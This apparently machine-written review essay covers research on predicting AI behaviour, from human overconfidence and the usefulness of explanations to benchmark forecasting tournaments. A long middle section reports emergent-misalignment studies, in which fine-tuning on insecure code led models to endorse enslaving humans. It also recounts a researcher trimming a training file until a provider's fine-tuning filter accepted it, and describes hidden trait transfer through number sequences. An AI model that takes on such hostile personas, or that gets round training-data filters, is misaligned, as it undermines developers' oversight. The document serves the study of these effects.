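Vafa and colleagues argue that a more capable model can give its users worse results. In their hypothetical example, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. A user might correctly limit the weaker model to arithmetic but trust the stronger one with all of mathematics, and so get more wrong answers from the stronger model.

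To check for this in real models, they combined BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. If b is the probability of success that people give to a question, and y is 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if not, then:

Score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

The weight α sets how much the model's wrong answers count. A value of 1 suits someone who would use the model whenever it is more likely than not to be right, and a value of 99 suits someone who would use it only when at least 99% sure it is right. Vafa and colleagues divide the total by its highest possible value, so a perfect forecaster scores 1.

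| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident about the largest models after a short interaction, which does the most harm when mistakes have serious consequences.

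The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the score at the 99% threshold favors weak models. A forecaster who knows only each model's overall accuracy would give every question about that model the same probability. That forecaster would score about 0.60 for a model that is right 40% of the time and about 0.22 for one that is right 80% of the time, despite knowing the same amount about both. Vafa and colleagues report similar results with cross-entropy (log loss), but that measure would have the same problem if they gave wrong answers extra weight.

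The eight scores at the 99% threshold are also close together, from 0.379 to 0.392. Right answers barely affect the score at this threshold, so it is roughly 1 minus the average probability of success that people gave to questions the model got wrong. That average was therefore a little over 60% for every model, large or small. The similarity is unsurprising, since respondents didn't know which model they were judging.

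### Using human difficulty as a guide

One reason for such mistakes is that people expect AI to struggle with the same problems as humans. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested whether this expectation is correct, using 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schools. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them and the average person solved 67%, but the problems that more people failed were not detectably harder for ChatGPT.

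Dreyfuss and Raux paid 911 people to predict how ChatGPT would do on a set of problems, and 222 people to predict how a randomly chosen person would do. For every 10-point increase in the percentage of people who failed a problem, forecasters lowered their estimate by about 6.5 percentage points for another person and about 3.2 points for ChatGPT. The right adjustment for ChatGPT was close to zero. Someone who gave ChatGPT an 82% chance on every problem would have had a Brier score of about 0.148, and adjusting that 82% for how hard people found each problem could only have made the score worse.

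Forecasters also drew the wrong conclusions from ChatGPT's failures. When it failed a problem that most people solve, they lowered their estimates of its performance on other problems more than when it failed a difficult one. Similarly, participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected an AI system's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

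More feedback doesn't always correct these expectations. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people chose 60 times between a human and an AI system to solve a problem, and saw the result each time. The AI system solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to use the AI system only for hard problems. When the AI system had a name and a human-like manner, 34% of participants ended up using it for both kinds, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box".

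How hard people find a question is still some guide to how a model will do on it, despite ChatGPT's results on one mathematics test. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that questions that are easy for people are also easy for models. But even the larger and more heavily trained models in the study had no range of easy questions on which users could safely rely on them. A person who expects more failures on hard questions will therefore be right on average, but a model may still fail on an easy one.

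Checking answers afterwards may not solve the problem either. Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, argued in the AlphaGalileo press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that people rely too much on models and fail to recognize wrong answers.

### Predicting an AI's landing and a person's

The studies above used language models, but an experiment with a video game more directly compared how well people predict AI with how well they predict other people. In *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023), 119 students in Switzerland played 30 rounds of a game in which the player lands a spaceship between two flags. They then watched the first 50% to 75% of 20 landings by an AI system and 20 by a human, and predicted whether each would succeed. They earned money for correct predictions but got no feedback between landings.

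Kandul and colleagues chose the recordings so that the AI system and the human each succeeded in 60% of landings. But the AI system tended to come down outside the flags and slide along the ground to the right spot, whereas people usually try to steady the ship above the landing pad first.

| Forecaster | AI landings right | Human landings right |
|---|---|---|
| Students who knew who was flying | 59% | 68% |
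| Students who didn't know | 58% | 66% |
| Always predicting success | 60% | 60% |

The students' figures combine their accuracy on successful and failed landings, which Kandul and colleagues report separately. The students beat a coin flip on both the human and the AI landings, but on the AI landings they did no better than someone who always predicted success. Telling them whether a human or an AI was flying made almost no difference, so the AI system was probably harder to predict because it flew unusually rather than because of the label "AI". The students thought they had predicted the human and AI landings equally well.

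Students who were better at the game did not make better predictions, although they thought they did. A student who landed 10 percentage points more of their own attempts estimated their prediction accuracy about 2 points higher, but their actual accuracy was essentially the same. The students landed only 10.5% of their attempts on average, so this comparison is weak evidence about experts at the game. Skill at the game is also different from experience in machine learning. A researcher who had trained such systems might have recognized the sliding maneuver as a common result of rewarding only a successful landing.

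### Do explanations help?

Researchers also test whether a language model's explanations of its answers help people predict what it will do. A person sees the model's answer to one question, with or without the explanation, and then predicts its answer to an altered version of the question. This measures *counterfactual simulatability*, or how well someone can predict what the model would do in a slightly different case. An explanation can improve these predictions even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

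Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, whether or not those answers were correct. The questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, required some general knowledge.

With explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The change in accuracy, which Hong and Roth describe as a gain, amounts to about 15 more correct predictions out of 700 and could easily be due to chance. The rise in confidence is too large to dismiss as chance, and the volunteers had little reason for it.

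Accuracy depended far more on how the researchers had altered the question than on whether the volunteers saw an explanation. When the researchers only replaced a word with a related one or changed "all" to "some", the volunteers were right about 80% of the time with or without an explanation. Many assumed that GPT-4 would give the same answer again. When the new question reversed an assumption in the original, accuracy was 36% without an explanation and 40% with one, both worse than flipping a coin.

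The volunteers' comments show how explanations helped or misled them. One explanation mentioned a program that provides free or reduced-price lunches to eligible students, which helped a volunteer predict the answer to a question about whether few students are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation, from GPT-4, compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

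Explanations appeared to help language models more than people. When Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to two language models, explanations raised the stronger one's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and the weaker one's by about 31. But these models could decline to predict, so some of the gain may have come from declining less often.

### Predicting success from a question's demands

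Even the people who chose 60 times between a human and an AI system saw at most 60 of the system's results, while a statistical predictor can learn from thousands. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built a predictor that needs only a question's demands and the model's results on earlier questions.

They wrote 18 scales for the demands of a question, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field or understanding of other people's minds. Each runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for arithmetic. Another scale covers volume, because ten simple additions require no harder reasoning than one but leave more room for error. A 19th rating measures how hard the answer is to guess,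 since multiple choice makes guessing easier.

A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues then graded 15 language models' answers to these questions. For each model, they trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict from the ratings whether the model would succeed. They compared these forests with two predictors that worked directly from the question's text: a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters, and a random forest that used an average of numerical codes for the question's words.

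| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest using demand ratings | 84% | 81% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 84% | 79% | 69% |
| Random forest using word codes | 81% | 74% | 48% |
| Model's average accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The figures show how often each method correctly picked out the question a model got right when it was paired with one the model got wrong, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones. The random forest using demand ratings was also well calibrated, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks. Training it took four seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned language model.

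The method's 75% on new benchmarks best indicates how it would do on unfamiliar questions. The predictor using word codes reached 81% on familiar tasks but fell to chance on new benchmarks, so it had probably learned little more than which kinds of question each model tends to get wrong. On familiar tasks, the model's average accuracy on each task would be a stronger baseline than a single average across all 63 tasks.

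The predictor using demand ratings also provides better evidence than Vafa and colleagues' scores on whether stronger models are harder to predict. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 71%, but o1 was harder to predict, with a pairwise accuracy on new benchmarks of 71%, compared with 83% for GPT-4o. Babbage-002, the weakest model, was also hard to predict, at 69%. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues say the strongest models were hard to predict partly because too few questions were hard enough to make them fail, and the weakest partly because too few questions were very easy.

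The method requires graded answers from the particular model being predicted. Fine-tuning could make those answers out of date, since it can change a model's behavior in ways that surprise researchers. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues did not compare the predictor with human forecasters. The 59% to 63% accuracy in the studies of students and volunteers is on a different scale from these pairwise figures, and those people had much less information about the system.

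### Whether experience helps

No study appears to have compared machine-learning experts with novices on any of these tasks. Experts may well predict better, since they have read more about how models fail and many use them every day, but using a model doesn't necessarily teach people how well it performs. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 participants each did tasks with one of six language models after reading a web page that described its abilities accurately, oversold them or undersold them. Participants' impressions of the model changed depending on whether it met their expectations and how confident they felt using it. The size of the change had no detectable relationship with how well they did on the tasks. The study measured impressions rather than predictions, so it doesn't show whether regular users would predict a model's answers better than beginners.

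A direct test would give experts, novices and a statistical predictor the same new questions and the same record of a model's past answers. It would also need a current model, since even Hong and Roth's 2026 study used GPT-4, released in 2023. Such a test needs more questions as models improve. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly, always predicting success is right 95% of the time, and a test with 1,000 questions contains only about 50 failures to predict.

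## Predicting what training will do to a model's conduct

Anyone who plans to fine-tune a model can't rely on its past answers. They have to predict from the training data and method how the model will behave, including on unrelated questions. Developers sometimes get this wrong. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, director of the research nonprofit TruthfulAI, describes models that Anthropic trained to answer every request, even harmful ones, so that it could measure their dangerous abilities. The models also developed some malicious tendencies that Anthropic had not intended.

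### Insecure code and hostile answers

The best-known surprise of this kind is *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained to behave badly on one narrow task starts to behave badly on many others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for simple code, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards, when asked about things unrelated to code, the model sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or expressed admiration for Nazis.

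Most of its answers were still normal. The rate of misaligned answers varies widely with the model, the training data and the test:

| Model | Trained to produce | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% on eight selected questions, 5.7% on questions fixed in advance |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Insecure code | About 5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical, financial or sports advice | 18% to 39% |
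| A base model | Insecure code | 58.2% |
| A base model | Secure code | 2.6% |

A base model has learned to continue text but hasn't been trained as an assistant. Its 58.2% isn't comparable with GPT-4o's 20%, because base models tend to reply in code unless the question is laid out like a coding task. Evans (2025), in a talk also titled *Emergent Misalignment*, reports that this layout raises the rate in every model, and that the effect is substantially stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o. Bad advice also had a large effect in a later test. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8% to 34.5% for models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

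Fairly small changes to the training data removed or altered the effect in GPT-4o:

- Secure code produced no misalignment.
- Insecure code that the user had asked for, for example to teach a security class, produced almost none.
- Training the model to accept harmful requests produced a different pattern. The insecure-code model still refused most such requests.
- Number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666, did produce misaligned answers, but the questions had to resemble the training data in format.

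A good forecaster would have to predict all of these results. Under the no-change rule, training on code does not change answers to other questions. That prediction is right for the first two datasets but wrong for the code with undisclosed flaws.

### What the researchers' survey measured

Before publishing, the team surveyed AI safety researchers who didn't know the results. Respondents read a long list that mixed the real results with other plausible ones, and judged how surprising each would be. Evans wrote in the announcement, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Emergent Misalignment*, that researchers found the real results "highly surprising", especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

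When people on Twitter called the result obvious, thezvi cited the survey as proof that most of them had not expected it. But the survey measured only what its respondents thought, and others may well have expected the result. In the later interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans described it more modestly as "a little survey" in which people did not expect the finding. Neither description gives the number of respondents, how the team chose them, or how they rated the other results on the list.

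A rating of surprise is also different from a probability. A researcher who gives each of 20 mutually exclusive outcomes a 5% chance would be surprised by any of them, even if the forecast were perfectly calibrated. A more useful measure would be how often respondents found a real result less surprising than an invented one (a form of pairwise accuracy). That would still be a rough measure, since some of the invented results might have proved true if anyone had run the experiments.

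Evans mentions no novices, so we can't tell from the survey whether experience in AI safety made people better or worse at predicting the result. If the respondents expected the model's other answers to stay the same, they did as well as the no-change rule on this question.

### An accidental discovery

The team found the effect by luck and then built the survey around it. Jan Betley, the paper's first author, describes the discovery in *finding emergent misalignment*. The researchers had trained the model for another project, on whether models can describe their own learned behavior. OpenAI's system rejected the training file, so Betley removed the most suspicious-looking examples until the file passed. The effect is very weak with 2,000 examples instead of 6,000, so a stricter filter might have hidden it.

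Betley then happened to ask the model how aligned it was with human values, and it gave itself a low score. A colleague suggested checking whether this was true. The model refused to provide a recipe for napalm, but it eventually gave a hostile answer to a question about humans and AI. The model gives a misaligned answer to the final wording of that question only about 5% of the time, so someone who asked it ten times would have about a 40% chance of seeing one.

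The survey can't show how often researchers misjudge an ordinary training run, because the team asked about a result that had already surprised them. Still, the result surprised even the people who had built the training data. Evans's team was surprised again in later work, when they trained models to call birds by their 19th-century names and some of the models began answering other questions as if they were living in the 19th century. Other models didn't, and Evans told 80,000 Hours that the team was still trying to understand why.

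### How strong the effect is

Critics argue there was less to predict than the headlines implied. They point out that on the questions fixed in advance, the insecure-code version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 5.7% of the time, close to the 5.2% for a jailbroken version. In open models, the effect of insecure code is weak, and harmless data may have as large an effect. *Position* (2026) reports that 5.9% of coherent answers were misaligned after training on unusual aesthetic tastes and 4.5% after training on crude toilet-related preferences, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study of insecure code.

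Others accept the numbers but interpret them differently. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* repeated the training on GPT-4o, and the resulting model wrote more like a person. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it proposed making kindness mandatory. The replicators suggest that the training had broken the restraints added to make GPT-4o a polite assistant. But they compared the retrained model only with the original GPT-4o. One of the original paper's authors replied that they should have compared it with the model trained on secure code, which also became less coherent but did not turn hostile. The replicators acknowledge that their explanation doesn't account for this, or for the effect of the number sequences.

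Some of the measured misalignment may also be the model carrying its trained task into answers to other questions. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a model trained on risky financial advice that gives more of it when asked "What is your wish?" Superficial features of the data matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but most of the apparent improvement depended on the length of the responses.

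These problems make it hard to score a forecast. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the cutoff and the choice of questions. A researcher who predicted that more than 10% of GPT-4o's answers would be misaligned would have been right on the eight selected questions but wrong on the ones fixed in advance. The large gap between GPT-4o and its controls on the selected questions still stands despite the weak results in open models, but someone who expected little to happen in a typical open model was nearly right.

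### Whether simulator theory predicted it

Some people argue that an existing theory already implied the result. According to simulator theory, which the pseudonymous writer Janus set out in 2022, a language model learns to imitate the people and characters in its training text. Training it as an assistant makes it usually imitate one helpful character. A helpful assistant wouldn't slip flaws into a beginner's code, so training the model on examples of this makes it more likely to imitate a malicious character, and malicious characters tend to be nasty in other ways too. A helpful assistant would write flawed code for a user who asked for it to teach a class, so training on those examples wouldn't have the same effect.

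The theory therefore explains the control experiments as well as the main result. It also fits a finding in the conference slides by Betley and colleagues. The base model gave misaligned answers 58.2% of the time when the prompt labeled its side of the conversation as the assistant's, compared with 5.6% when the prompt labeled it as a second user's.

Applying the theory beforehand would have been harder, because several characters might write flawed code without saying so. A spy would behave normally elsewhere to avoid suspicion, a security teacher's assistant would be harmless, and an internet troll would be unpleasant about everything. One supporter of the theory, writing after the results were known, gave the troll a probability of no more than about 20%. Someone reasoning this way in advance might have considered broad hostility possible and still bet against it.

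Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory or argument that had predicted the result. The closest prediction that supporters of simulator theory cite is a warning, written more than a year earlier, that rewarding a model for pleasing people could bring out the manipulative behavior it had learned from human text. That warning was broadly correct, but it didn't specify a training set and a result that could have proved it wrong. Colin Fraser, whom thezvi quotes, had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, but almost any strange result would have confirmed that prediction.

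Forecasts became more specific once the first result was out, and at least two were right. Claude 3.7 gave an 85% chance that the effect would also appear in a base model, which earned a Brier score of 0.02. Janus, who had not yet read the paper, expected more capable models of the same type to show a stronger effect, as GPT-4.1 later did. A blogger picked out these two forecasts, and two are far too few to measure skill. Researchers do sometimes anticipate results, and many of the forecasts that Shenoy and colleagues collected before their safety experiments were correct.

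### Predicting the effect from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that measurements of a model and its training data, rather than intuition, can predict emergent misalignment before training. They ran the training examples through the original model and averaged its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They then measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from that average. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, questions closer to the average drew more malicious answers after training. The average correlation with distance was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before training.

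The method is less accurate for single questions than the correlation of −0.73 suggests. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance and averaged the answers' scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise. If −0.73 is the correlation for these group averages, a correlation of about −0.23 across individual questions would be enough to produce it, assuming a linear relationship and independent noise. They also reported the result for the model layer with the best correlation, although many other layers showed the same pattern.

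Their measure ranks questions for a model that someone has already decided to train. It doesn't directly forecast whether a new dataset will cause misalignment at all, and people were surprised that insecure code did. The format of the data clearly matters, since rewriting the same content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5%. How well the model knows the task may matter too. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment spread further from tasks the model had previously learned to do well, though this comparison used artificial data and only six tasks.

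The effects of training are harder to predict when people can see nothing wrong with the data. Evans describes an experiment in which a model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model built from the same base developed that preference after training on the numbers. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast such effects without doing the training. Their method averages the original model's activations on the training examples, multiplies the average by a chosen factor and adds the result to the model's activations while it answers test questions. The altered answers serve as the forecast.

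They tested it on datasets meant to make the model Qwen3-14B favor a particular animal, place or leader. The table shows how often the model named each one as its favorite:

| Favorite | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |

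The forecasts got the direction right in three cases out of four, and two of them were close. On average they missed by 40.5 percentage points, compared with 46.0 for the no-change rule. On four other datasets, the method predicted how often the model would give unsafe answers. It missed by an average of 4.0 points, compared with 4.2 for the no-change rule.

Even this small advantage may be overstated, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of factors and used the one that gave the best result, which a forecaster can't do before knowing the outcome. The baselines in their paper were easier to beat than the no-change rule. Two of them, a keyword search and a language model's reading of the data, forecast 0% for every bias. The study also doesn't show that experts would have done worse, because people had helped to filter out any examples that looked related to the bias, and nobody asked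 them for a forecast.

Researchers have also trained a language model to predict how it would answer after being fine-tuned on a given set of examples. A version with 4 billion parameters predicted the spread of bad advice from one subject to another better than several simple baselines did, but a version with 0.5 billion did not. The researchers then tried to reproduce cases that a person couldn't easily guess, but failed in models of up to 14 billion parameters, so they could not test the predictor on the kind of result that had surprised people.

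## Forecasting benchmark scores

Emergent misalignment surprised researchers, but almost none of them had written down a forecast beforehand. Forecasts of benchmark scores, which measure how well models do on fixed sets of tasks, are better documented. Since 2016, several organizations have asked people to predict the highest score AI will reach by a certain date, or when it will first manage a certain task. Scores have usually risen faster than people predicted.

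### Two early attempts

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, writing good Python code or winning at the computer game StarCraft. For each milestone, the researchers gave the number of years until they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of AI reaching it. Levermore (2023) checked the median answers six and a half years later and judged that AI had reached 10 of the milestones, close to the researchers' forecast of about nine. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. The score would have been worse if every forecast number of years had been multiplied by 1.5 (0.27) or divided by 1.5 (0.29).

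The researchers got the overall pace about right but were not very good at predicting which milestones AI would reach first. Giving every milestone a 31% chance, the share that AI actually reached, would also have produced a Brier score of 0.21, although nobody knew that share in advance. Levermore's list of dates and outcomes gives the researchers a pairwise accuracy of about 62%, counting ties as half. AI reached a quarter of the milestones that Levermore scored as 10% forecasts, including writing Python code and turning a photograph into video. It missed four of the seven scored as 50% forecasts, including laundry and StarCraft. Levermore rounded the probabilities down, but interpolating between the researchers' dates gives about the same Brier score. The survey included no superforecasters, and Levermore scored no novices.

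Five years later Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher whose group had created a benchmark of competition mathematics problems called MATH, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on four benchmarks. The best score on MATH was then 6.9%, and the forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022. It reached 50.3%, because of a result released on the day the question closed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, they expected 57%, and the best model scored about 68%. Scores on a video benchmark also rose faster than they expected, but scores on a test of recognizing images deliberately altered to cause errors rose more slowly.

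The forecasters missed the MATH score by 38 percentage points, slightly better than the no-change rule, which would have missed by 43. Steinhardt argued that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the forecasters, but none had registered forecasts that could test this. Some researchers registered forecasts in the contest's second year, and Sarma and colleagues report that these researchers were better calibrated than the superforecasters, who still guessed too low.

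### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Its 172 questions covered AI, nuclear weapons, climate and disease. The participants also spent four months trying to persuade one another, but neither group changed the other's views much, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

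By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. On four of them, about AI, the two groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
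| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but they were still badly wrong. If each row is treated as a yes-or-no question, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, both worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Rapid improvement in language models drove all four results, so the four errors are not independent.

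Not all the experts specialized in AI. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, which analyzes the tournament's questions about the cost and efficiency of training, groups all the experts together because so few AI specialists answered. About two-thirds of that group specialized in AI or in existential risk generally. The group expected spending on training to grow by 6% to 20% a year, and the superforecasters expected 6% to 11%. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, estimated 34% to 91%. If Epoch's estimate is right, both groups underestimated growth in training spending as well as benchmark results.

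Across all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappeared. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports nearly identical accuracy for superforecasters and for experts answering questions in their own field. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, low enough that only about 3% of participants would be expected to score worse. The median forecast of all participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that this median forecast beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

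The organizers attribute the success of these two rules to the kinds of questions that resolved, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The four AI questions do not fit this description well. The organizers' summary gives no separate scores for the rules on AI, but the no-change rule would clearly have failed there, since it predicts no Olympiad gold and no progress on the three benchmarks.

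Trend extrapolation might have done much better, at least on MATH. The best score had risen from 6.9% to 50.3% in ten months, and a straight line through those two points passes 90% within another year. Two points are very little evidence of a trend, and the method would have been harder to apply to the Olympiad. Individuals did lose to simple rules on 38 mixed questions, but that doesn't show they would lose on AI questions alone.

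The tournament also does not show whose long-term views to trust. The superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the experts at 6%. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of such risks.

### Readers of an AI newsletter forecast 2025

Around the end of 2024, a group with much more aggressive expectations predicted AI progress in 2025 for a survey by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI analyzed the answers of 421 respondents, most of whom came through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

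Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast. The last column shows how many of these intervals contained the result.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking-competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
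| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The median forecast was more accurate than a baseline that simply repeated the starting score. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the forecast was off by an average of 10 points, while the baseline would have been off by 30. The forecast was also closer on RE-Bench.

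The close match on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its model o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The combined median fell between the two, almost exactly at the final result.

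Among the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off for Cybench, where they were too low. Epoch AI suggests two reasons, based on the few dozen explanations that respondents wrote. Some respondents reasoned that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend, and many expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which would invite scrutiny. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, and some respondents argued that scores would quickly approach the maximum because companies train their models to do well on it. Some forecasts for RE-Bench were impossibly high, above the 1.82 that Epoch AI calculates as the theoretical maximum.

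On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the actual result. But fewer than half of the people who answered each question gave an interval, and all the intervals for a benchmark were checked against the same result. Five results are too few to show that the respondents were well calibrated.

The respondents did worse on questions about the effects of AI. They underestimated the three companies' revenue, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. Annualized revenue was already about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected it to double or triple in a year, which would have taken it to $19 billion at most from the correct starting point, but it grew almost fivefold. Their forecasts of public concern were far too high, missing by 1.4 percentage points, while the no-change rule would have missed by about 0.2.

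Respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models pose. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, which gives the forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% for each. A model could meet OpenAI's definition by devising a truly new threat, which many respondents had argued a model would struggle to do. It could also meet the definition by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training in a field such as biology, which respondents did not expect so soon.

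About a quarter of the survey's respondents reported no AI experience, so Epoch AI could have tested whether experience improves accuracy. It instead compared respondents by when they expected machines to outperform human workers. Those who expected this after 2030 forecast benchmark scores slightly more accurately, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

The only other evidence on experience is a few individual results. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the ranks of three of its staff, who study AI progress: 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. If ranks were random, three people would all place in the top 41 about once in a thousand tries. However, staff could choose whether to be named, so the list may leave out some who did worse. Staff also have practice in forecasting as well as knowledge of AI, and their ranks don't show which helped.

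### An expert panel that was too slow

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which runs a monthly survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, technical staff at AI companies, economists and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In one early round, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

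Of those 277 experts, only 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, and 157 were economists or staff of policy think tanks. Some of the economists and think-tank staff may have known little about how models improve on benchmarks, but Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four groups' forecasts. Either technical training made little difference to these forecasts, or all four groups relied on much the same public information.

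The panel's forecasts for programming soon proved too low. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already matched the 2030 forecast by scoring 33% on one set of problems (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*).

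This looks less dramatic as a count of problems. A reader commented under the institute's post that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time. The question was also about the best score by any model, so having several models and several problem sets gave more chances for a lucky result.

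But the scores have since risen too far for luck to explain. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) puts the best result on LiveCodeBench Pro at 53% by the end of 2025. Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, compared the panel's forecasts, including his own, with results up to October 2026.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
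| FrontierMath score | Median expert: 75% by 2030; median member of the public: 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task a model completes 80% of the time | Most panelists: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Task length here means how long a task takes a skilled person, a measure METR developed. On FrontierMath, only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more by 2030. Todd forecast a higher score than most of the panel but still expected a score of only 32% by the end of 2026. He attributes his errors partly to doubting that the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one.

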